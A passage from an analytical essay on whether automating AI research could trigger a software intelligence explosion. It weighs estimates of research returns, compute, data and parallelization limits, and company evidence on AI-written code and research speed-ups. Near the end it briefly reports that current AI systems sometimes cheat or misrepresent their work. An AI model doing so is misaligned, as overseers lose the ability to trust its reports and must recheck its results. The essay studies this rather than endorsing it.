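The average r of 1.39 leaves little room for this error. If growth in compute produced 28 percent of the measured progress, counted in doublings, the true r would be 1. For the lowest of the three central estimates, the figure is 17 percent, and for the highest it is 47 percent. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain might come from a few innovations that work better at larger scales, though it doesn't settle how much. It also suggests that most software progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Researchers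 could test this by training old algorithms on new data and new algorithms on old data, then comparing the results. Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments on this question because they think little more can be learned from the historical records.

Other errors make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates cover only the main phase of training, in which a language model learns from a huge amount of text. They leave out post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems step by step, and improvements to the software that lets it use tools. If post-training alone made a model much better at research, these estimates would not count that as a gain in quality. According to Epoch AI, some of the analyses also use figures for software progress that are too conservative.

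The count of papers about language also leaves out researchers in other fields whose ideas language models use. For example, "residual connections", which help information pass through many layers of a network, came largely from work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think a similar omission in their OpenAI estimate probably makes r look too low. Universities contributed ideas, but their numbers of staff and computers probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth rate of research effort and raise the estimate of r.

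It is also unclear how training efficiency translates into research ability, so the estimates could be too high or too low. The size of an automated workforce depends on the cost of running a finished model, but the estimates measure the cost of training one. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running a model with a given ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. Part of that fall came from better hardware, but even the low end is much faster than the threefold yearly improvement in training efficiency. If software accounts for most of the fall, the workforce could grow faster than the estimates assume. Ho and Whitfill point out that if output is measured as intelligence instead of efficiency, it has plausibly grown much more slowly, which would lower r.

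Nobody has measured most of these errors, so assuming that they cancel out would be a mistake. The error from growing compute is especially important because that growth produced the gains, and a software explosion would have to happen without it. Omitting post-training probably causes a large error too, since much of the recent progress in language models came from it. The evidence is consistent with an r somewhat above or somewhat below 1.

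### Thorstad and Chollet

Thorstad thinks the singularity hypothesis should carry a heavy burden of proof. In his version of the hypothesis, machine intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by as much as ours exceeds that of mice. He considers this so improbable at the outset that a few suggestive arguments can't make it credible. He illustrates how much its defenders assume with a model from Bostrom's book in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18.

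One of Thorstad's five reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are near the surface and easy to fool, but the remaining ones are deeper and cleverer, so each catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad argues that the history of computer chips suggests AI is not an exception.

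Chips are a poor example for his argument. Research productivity fell 18-fold, as he says, but density increased more than three-millionfold over the same period. If chips had supplied their own research labour, and productivity had fallen by the same amount for each gain in density, progress would have accelerated dramatically. The rest of the data in Bloom and colleagues' working paper supports his argument much better. Of the paper's 14 estimates of β, 11 are above 1, which means an r below 1. Many of the estimates overlap, since each crop appears twice and four estimates come from similar sets of companies. Still, someone who knew only that AI was a field of research would have good reason to expect its r to be below 1. The estimates for AI and other software are a reason to revise that expectation somewhat, because they concern AI itself or closely related fields.

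The burden of proof that Thorstad places on his opponents also depends on what they claim. It is much harder to show that growth will continue until machines are far more intelligent than people than to show that AI research will become several times as fast for a year or two. Chan and colleagues argue only that the second is possible. Their claim needs less evidence than the hypothesis Thorstad attacks, but it is also much weaker than the claim that such a speedup is likely.

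The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that science advances at a steady pace even though the resources devoted to it keep growing. If decades of growth in the number of scientists only kept progress steady, there is no obvious reason to expect an explosion when machines add to the research effort.

How reassuring this is depends on what "steady" means. Life expectancy at birth in the United States has risen steadily since 1950 in the sense that each decade adds a similar amount, about 1.8 years. Chip density has also risen steadily, but each decade multiplies it by about 32. On a graph, that growth is a straight line if measured in doublings and an increasingly steep curve if measured in transistors. An AI that became twice as efficient every few months might likewise seem to advance steadily while greatly increasing the amount of work a data centre could do.

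Chollet's argument is stronger if we measure science by how important its discoveries are. By that standard, doing much more research may not make major breakthroughs more frequent. A company could then run a hundred times as many AI researchers and still wait just as long for the next idea as important as the transformer. But an explosion could still happen if many minor improvements were enough to make the next models better at research.

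### A workforce that grows with its own output

The crucial difference between automated AI research and the historical cases is that better AI would add to the research labour, whereas better corn seeds and new drugs didn't add plant breeders or chemists. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, like the equation for full automation, assumes that research labour grows in proportion to the quality of AI software. In Thorstad's pond, this would be like gaining another fisherman with every few fish caught. The remaining fish would still be harder to catch, but more and more people would be trying to catch them.

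Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. They think that under full automation, the current pace of efficiency improvements could expand an AI workforce a hundredfold in months or years. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that such feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

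Thorstad partly anticipates this reply in a footnote, where he explains that diminishing research productivity is about what a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research AI systems could supply. That makes his premise easier to defend, but to rule out an explosion he also needs the claim that the supply of research will grow too slowly.

The table below shows how much the growing workforce helps. It gives the pace of progress after quality has doubled once, as a percentage of the pace before, calculated from the returns measured in different fields with λ set to 1. In one column the workforce stays the same size, and in the other it doubles along with quality.

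| Field | r | Pace with a fixed workforce | Pace if the workforce doubles too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 5 | 87% | 174% |
| AI, average of three subfields | 1.39 | 61% | 121% |
| Company sales revenue | 0.9 | 47% | 93% |
| Computer chess | 0.825 | 43% | 86% |
| Whole US economy | 0.3 | 9% | 19% |
| Corn yields | 0.2 | 4% | 9% |

The chip, company, economy and corn figures come from Bloom and colleagues, who count equipment as part of research effort. The returns to labour alone would be lower, so the figure for chips in particular is too high. The table is also based on the assumption that new machine researchers are as good as the old ones and have everything they need to work.

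In every field, doubling the workforce makes progress twice as fast as it would otherwise be. Progress then accelerates if harder ideas would have slowed it by less than half, as with chips and, on the central estimates, AI. It doesn't accelerate in chess or corn. Since progress can accelerate while ideas get harder to find, the reply defeats the inference from "ideas get harder to find" to "there will be no explosion". But concluding that there will be an explosion still requires showing that r is above 1, and the measurements for AI are too close to that threshold to show this.

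The equation may also fail when a workforce grows this quickly. Ho and Whitfill point out that economists designed it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and their output grow by a few percent a year. Replacing several thousand people with several million machines would be growth far outside that range.

Chan and colleagues accept that even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits. How much progress accelerates before then depends on how soon r starts to fall. Suppose r starts at 1.39 and declines by the same amount with every tenfold improvement, reaching zero at Forethought's limit of a trillionfold. It would fall below 1 after software had improved about 2,300-fold. With a λ of 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, this would take roughly two years, and progress would peak at a little over three times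 its starting speed. Software quality would double about eleven times in those two years, compared with five or six times at a constant pace. That would be a very large change in a short time, but it would barely meet the definition of an intelligence explosion. If r instead stayed at 1.39 until software was close to the limit, progress would pass ten times its starting speed in just under two years and continue to accelerate.

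## Limits from computing power, data, time and tasks that still need people

The estimates of r assume that automated researchers have everything else they need. If twenty million AI researchers had only the chips and data of a few thousand people, they might spend most of their time waiting. Even if r is well above 1, progress could stall for lack of computing power for experiments, data to learn from, time for steps that nobody can speed up, or people to do the tasks that AI can't.

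### Computing power for experiments

An AI company uses its chips to run AI researchers, test their ideas in experiments and train the next model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats each use as a separate possible bottleneck. Better software lets the same chips run more researchers, but it doesn't automatically let those researchers run more experiments. Moving chips from one use to another helps only up to a point. If half the chips already run experiments, switching the rest to experiments would only double the number of experiments, and would leave no chips to run the researchers.

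How much a shortage of experiments matters depends on whether extra researchers can make up for it. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Coal and gas are substitutes for an electricity company, which can burn more coal when gas is scarce. Taxis and drivers are complements, since a firm with ten taxis gains almost nothing from its hundredth driver. Extra AI researchers might reduce the number of experiments needed by designing them more carefully and rejecting weak ideas before testing them. But if every promising idea eventually needs a test on a large model, a queue will form however clever the researchers are.

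Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard economic formula in which research effort, F, depends on research compute, K, and labour, L:

F = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, describes how easily one input replaces the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Suppose γ is one half and a company starts with one unit each of compute and labour, so its research effort, F, is 1. It then gets a million times as much labour but no more compute. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 250,000-fold. If σ is 0.5, it roughly doubles, and adding more labour can't raise it above 2. If σ is 0, it doesn't rise at all.

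The condition for a software intelligence explosion therefore depends on σ. If σ is above 1, an r above 1 is still enough. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ). With γ at two thirds, the share that Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI, r would have to exceed 3, and they estimated it at about 0.96 for the company. If σ is below 1, research effort cannot grow past a limit, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as the technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

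Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the mix of compute and staff that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek used for research between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. A company that buys far more compute per employee after a small fall in its relative price is treating the two as substitutes. The 27 yearly observations gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, researchers can easily replace compute, and a fixed stock of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

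They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more of these large experiments.

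The same history can support both conclusions. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to salaries and a company buys a hundred times as much per researcher, it seems to be readily replacing people with computers. But if its largest model has also grown a hundredfold, each researcher gets the same number of full-sized experiments as before, even though each experiment costs ten times as much relative to a salary. By this measure, the company seems unable to manage with fewer experiments.

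Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of full-sized experiments never changes in the data, which especially weakens the alternative version. The baseline estimate is also less secure than its small standard error suggests. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if the price of compute is calculated differently. The last figure is below the threshold, where by Whitfill and Wu's own reasoning an explosion is implausible, although they call these results qualitatively similar.

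The disagreement is about whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues point out that if they do, more efficient software doesn't increase the number of experiments a company can run. A method that halves the computation needed for an experiment also lets the company train a model that would once have taken twice as many chips, and experiments scaled up to match that model use up the savings.

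Researchers can predict some features of large models from very small ones, so experiments may not have to grow in this way. A company with equal amounts of compute for research and training can run one full-sized experiment, or a thousand experiments at a thousandth of the size if those are informative enough. But a constant thousandfold advantage doesn't affect whether Whitfill and Wu's condition holds. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests, and nobody knows how long they could do so. Small tests would have missed much of the transformer's advantage, for example, because it appears mainly at large scale. Other improvements need no training run, such as a quicker way to run a finished model, which engineers can test on the model itself. A shortage of experiments would therefore slow some kinds of progress much more than others.

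### Data

Language models have improved partly by learning from more text. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. Companies also pay experts to demonstrate difficult tasks, but people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for a system that is already better than they are. Epoch AI suggests that most software progress may come from better data, in which case a shortage would affect the main source of that progress.

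Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and programming, where it partly avoids the data problem because models learn from their own successful attempts, and a company can produce as many of those as its chips allow. AI research shares some of this advantage, since an AI system can change a training method, run a small test and see whether the new model learns faster. But every attempt uses computing power, so a company that solves its data problem this way may make its compute problem worse.

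Biology often has no such quick check. Suppose it takes one minute to test a program and three months to complete a study in mice. If each test has to build on the result of the last, a system can get through about 525,000 rounds of program tests in a year, but only four rounds of mouse studies. Running a thousand mouse studies at once would provide more data in each round, but it wouldn't increase the number of rounds. Mouse studies would also cost more than software tests and give noisier results.

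A shortage of data therefore seems more likely to limit what an intelligence explosion produces than to prevent one from starting. AI could become far better than any person at writing software and improving AI while medical knowledge still advanced at the pace of clinical trials. That would weaken the link that Chalmers's argument requires between the self-amplifying skill and the other abilities people care about. Such a system could still be dangerous, since it wouldn't need to be good at medicine to break into computer networks. AI research itself also includes decisions that no quick test can check, such as which direction to pursue.

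### Time and research in parallel

Training a leading model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company could shorten the wait by improving an existing model or by using more efficient methods to reach the same ability with less training. But using an efficiency gain to save time leaves less of it for making the model more capable. If training becomes ten times as efficient, the company can match its old model in nine days instead of 90, but it has to train for the full 90 days to turn the whole gain into greater capability. Ord showed that a minimum time for each generation of AI rules out infinite growth but not dangerously fast growth.

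The economist Phil Trammell examines a more general limit on speed in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He explains that doubling everything that goes into a factory at least doubles its output, because a second factory can do exactly what the first does. But two research teams that do the same work produce hardly more than one, since nobody needs the same discovery twice. More researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

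The innovation equation allows for some duplication through λ, but it still implies that a large enough workforce could make progress at any speed. If λ is 0.5, a workforce a trillion times as large makes progress a million times as fast. Trammell finds this implausible. He imagines a factory where robots make robots and asks how quickly engineers could double its productivity. With today's tools, no number of engineers could do it in ten minutes. They would have to identify, install and test improvements, and probably repeat the process several times.

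AI research has similar delays. Some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. If a discovery takes five experiments in a row and each lasts two days, it will take ten days even with a million researchers. The researchers also need to avoid repeating each other's work and to learn from each other's results. Copies of an AI model can do this more easily than people in some respects, because they can share code and experimental records without years of training, but they also tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

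He proposes that research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology that lets them work in parallel. Examples of this technology include an accurate simulator of the robot factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates a team of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual models remain correct. If it lags behind the workforce but still improves faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion happens more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress won't keep accelerating.

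Almost nobody has measured how quickly the ability to use researchers in parallel improves. Trammell thinks that in the past, technology was usually held back more by a shortage of researchers than by an inability to use them in parallel. If so, there is little to learn about this limit from historical data, because it was seldom reached. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and observing when additional agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way.

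Trammell still expects that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. His argument is mainly a reason to distrust precise forecasts of when it would happen. It also makes estimates of r above 1 weaker evidence for an explosion. In his model, a software loop with fixed inputs still won't explode if r is below 1, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees that it will.

### Tasks that still need people

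Even an AI that does research very quickly may have to wait for a person. If it can write and run an experiment in minutes but a manager needs a day to decide which experiment to run next, making the AI faster will hardly speed up the project. According to Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the tasks it doesn't perform hold back the rest.

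*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds these ideas into a model of AI research. Unlike many earlier models, it doesn't assume that enough mediocre researchers can replace one genius. It divides AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work a given amount of compute does on those tasks. The model holds the numbers of human researchers and chips fixed.

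Suppose AI can do a share α of the tasks and there are L human researchers. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output cannot exceed

L · (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ now describes how easily research tasks, rather than compute and labour, can substitute for each other. The formula combines two effects. When AI takes over half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. In addition, a huge amount of work on the automated tasks can partly make up for scarce work on the others. With Tadepalli's central value of σ, 0.61, this raises output almost threefold again, so the ceiling is about 6 times what people could produce alone. With σ near 0, no amount of work on one task can make up for a shortage in another, and the ceiling is only 2 times.

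The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of research output without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 130,000 |

If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the ceiling on research output could be 10 times what humans produce alone or 370 times, depending on σ. Tadepalli acknowledges that nobody has estimated σ for AI research. He took 0.61 from Epoch AI's model of automation and considered values from 0 to 0.83. Progress may also speed up by less than research output does. If λ is 0.5, a 370-fold increase in output makes progress about 19 times as fast.

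Output can approach a high ceiling only if there is enough AI labour. For example, a company with 5,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 20,000 more can't produce more than five times what its people produce alone, even if AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and the ceiling is 370 times. Teaching AI to do more tasks would only spread the same computing power more thinly. If AI instead needed less computing power but learned no new tasks, the work that still needed people would eventually limit output. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

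He calculates a separate return for each, similar to r. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles for the same increase in effort. Both have to be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

There is no complete list of AI research tasks from which to measure capability, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He estimates, from how long people took to complete METR's tasks, that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. If half of all research work needed people today, three doublings would reduce that to about 3 percent. He attributes 46 percent of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to larger training runs, and that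 second part would stop if the stock of chips stayed fixed. His resulting estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

That figure is well above the threshold of 1, but it rests on little data. The 60 percent comes from only 15 tasks, which took people between four and 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli includes every task longer than one hour, the percentage falls to about 30. Either using that lower percentage or setting σ to 0 would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4, and doing both would reduce them to roughly 0.5, well below the threshold. The method also treats a task's length as its difficulty. If research depends on short decisions that AI makes badly, such as whether a surprising result is worth pursuing, it may still need people even when AI can complete longer tasks.

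Efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, only slightly faster than the 2.4-fold annual growth in research staff at leading companies. The 2.5 is an average of four estimates that differ widely. The falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a science test suggests a 3.2-fold improvement each year, which by itself would give returns of about 1.4. If he counted only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, efficiency would have improved by about 9 percent a year and the returns would be about 0.1. This low figure covers training models rather than running them, but it is still relevant because the other gains depend on growing compute.

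Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible inputs. In 49 percent of them, both returns were above 1 and an explosion followed. In another 37 percent, only the capability returns were above 1. He warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

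The model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out compute for experiments and for training new models. Simulations that end in an explosion might not do so if experiments were scarce. Other omissions could make an explosion look less likely than it is. In the model, some tasks always need people, so it can't describe what would happen after full automation. It also doesn't separately account for AI that chooses research directions better than the best human scientists. Such an AI would count only as more efficient at that task, although better choices might make all the other work more valuable.

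### When hardware improves too

Tadepalli keeps the number of chips fixed because he thinks an explosion could happen too quickly for new ones to matter. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. Progress in one part of the economy can help research in others, as when better software leads to better chips, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In one simulation, complete automation of software research and only 5 percent automation elsewhere led to a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years. Infinite growth is impossible, so the date only indicates how strongly the loops reinforce each other.

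Davidson and colleagues also find that tasks that still need people don't prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. This agrees with the capability condition in Tadepalli's model, where the share of work that needs people never reaches zero but has to shrink fast enough for an explosion to happen. Chan and colleagues treat Davidson's finding as indirect evidence, because nobody knows which tasks will be hardest to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

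The two models differ more about efficiency. With a fixed number of chips, only better software can increase the supply of AI labour, so slow progress in efficiency would prevent an explosion. If AI also speeds up hardware research, new chips can supply more AI labour and run more experiments. A shortage might then only delay an explosion, as in Forethought's scenario where rapid progress resumes after a pause.

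## How much AI research AI already does, and whether progress has accelerated

An intelligence explosion would probably begin inside an AI company, so the companies' own records are a good place to look for early signs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code that went into its systems in May. But writing code is only part of research, and progress doesn't necessarily speed up as much as researchers do, so this figure doesn't show that AI is improving several times as fast as before.

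### Share, speed-up and pace

The share of AI research that AI does, how much faster researchers work, and how much faster AI improves can differ widely, but reports on this subject often confuse them.

AI could write 80 percent of the code in AI research and speed up progress by less than 2 percent. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, spending ten on writing code and 30 on choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them. An AI model then takes over 80 percent of the coding, which saves eight hours, but the researcher spends six hours explaining the tasks and checking the code. The same work now takes 38 hours, so the researcher is about 5 percent faster. Research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour contributes a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI, total effort rises by a factor of the cube root of 1.05, or less than 2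 percent.

Better coding models would help only up to a point. If AI wrote all the code instantly and perfectly, the week's work would still take 30 hours. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. With *p* at a quarter, the result can't exceed 1.33 however large *s* gets. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its engineers and their AI agents now produce code faster than people can review it.

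Even a huge increase in research labour might not speed up progress much. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes an imaginary company with 1,000 technical staff, 800 of whom look for routine improvements to existing methods. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that such improvements let a company do about four times as much with the same computing power each year. With ten times as many researchers, most of them automated, the yearly gain might rise to 40-fold, eightfold or only 4.8-fold. Efficiency now doubles every six months, and would double about every 2.3, 4 or 5.3 months in those three cases. The essay treats the 40-fold gain as unlikely, since people may already be finding most of the practical improvements, and even that gain would make progress less than three times as fast.

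### What the companies count

Anthropic's 80 percent figure is the share of lines of code reaching the company's production systems that its records attribute to Claude. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released the coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The current figure may be too low, because the records have gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. But a line count gives a routine settings file the same weight as a new training method of the same length.

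Another Anthropic measure, closer to research itself, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning it does the work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. If those models overrate work like their own, the true share is lower, though a constant bias could hardly explain a rise this steep. A share of 26 percent also allows only a modest speed-up. If that work no longer took people any time, and everything else took as long as before, they would finish the same projects about 35 percent faster.

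OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines such an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed or how much help it may receive. Over the preceding six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. "Intern" seems a fair description, since an intern also needs someone to choose the task and step in when it goes wrong.

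By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An hour spent on a failed approach counts as much as an hour that leads to a discovery.

Spending on agents is somewhat more informative, because the chips that run them could do other work. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of AI output a day at customer prices. In a blog post, Willison (2026) describes a chart on which this figure was close to zero in February and about $150 in June. He guesses that it jumped in late July because staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI clearly thinks the agents are useful. However,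 high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output, and the company expects overall progress to lag behind these figures because research has many other bottlenecks.

### How much faster researchers work

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, it asked 130 research staff how their output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much.

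People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Joel Becker and colleagues at METR found in 2025 that AI tools slowed experienced open-source programmers down. Anthropic cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate the benefit, and therefore thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. In a broader METR survey in 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

Some of the extra output is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But if Anthropic would never have spent four years on the problem, the fixes did not save it four years. Their benefit was fewer errors, which may have been worth much less to the company than four years of a person's work.

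Tests with a fixed task avoid some of these problems. Anthropic asks each new model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. This is strong evidence that Claude became much better at this kind of task within a year. Anthropic warns against assuming that real training would speed up 52 times, since the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is.

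A large gain in one step may also produce a much smaller gain in the whole process. Suppose training requires two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 52 times as cheap. The total cost falls from 2 units to about 1.02, so training becomes almost twice as efficient. Making that step even cheaper would then hardly reduce the total. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses this kind of reasoning to explain why AI-assisted research might produce a "growth spurt" that ends once AI has improved the parts it's good at.

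An AI's ability to choose the next research step is harder to test than its ability to speed up code. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had chosen an unproductive direction. It showed its models everything up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher made the better choice. It preferred the model's choice 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview.

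Anthropic had selected these moments because the researchers had made mistakes in them, which favoured the models. On 127 other moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Taken at face value, the two results imply that Mythos Preview would make the better choice more than half the time only if researchers went wrong in more than two thirds of their decisions. The improvement between models is evidence of better judgment, but a researcher who always followed the model's advice would probably do worse.

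AI has also attempted whole research projects. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one without losing too much of the stronger model's ability. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

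Anthropic acknowledges that large gaps remain in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue. Other evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that generated its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Current systems, they add, sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work. This reduces the speed-up, because someone has to check results that look correct.

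### Has AI progress accelerated?

A broad measure of AI ability should rise more steeply if progress has accelerated. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines about 40 benchmarks into one score. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes it in a talk as an attempt to represent all of AI progress (Clark, 2026, in *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*).

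The best score on Epoch AI's index was about 126 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. It reached 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The index began to rise about 90 percent faster around April 2024, but AI systems doing research can hardly have caused this, because the change came almost a year before Claude Code was released. Since April 2024 the pace has been fairly steady, at about 14 or 15 points a year on Epoch AI's estimates and about 16 a year between GPT-5 and Astra. It therefore did not clearly change while AI took over most of the coding at Anthropic.

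More computing power and ordinary research are enough to explain a slope of this size. According to figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to the index. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year. Together, these trends would raise the index by 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than it has risen.

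AI may have contributed even though the trend is a straight line, because if improvements are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without coding agents. The index also can't include models that companies use internally until someone outside can test them. Still, a large acceleration that had lasted for a year should be visible by now. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Todd similarly concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress by much.

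Anthropic's internal data suggest a larger effect. In September 2026 the company said it had not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. METR then investigated, using Anthropic's internal data and the company's own index of AI ability. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's conclusions. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic in late 2025. It said its guess was that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic has not published the data.

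METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80 percent of that increase, it has raised the pace to 1.8 times what it was, just short of a doubling. Anthropic's September finding and METR's later estimate are therefore closer than they seem. Woodhouse reports in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025, and concludes that the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic used the term for an AI system that can design and develop its successor entirely by itself. People still choose the research directions at Anthropic, so doubling its pace falls well short of that definition.

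One company's progress can also speed up while the frontier moves at the same rate, because a company that starts behind its rivals improves faster than they do while it catches up. Todd made this point about revenue, saying that the industry's income seemed to be accelerating because of Anthropic, but might stop accelerating once Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI. Catching up could also explain part of the difference between the public index and Anthropic's own, though only a small part if METR's guess is correct.

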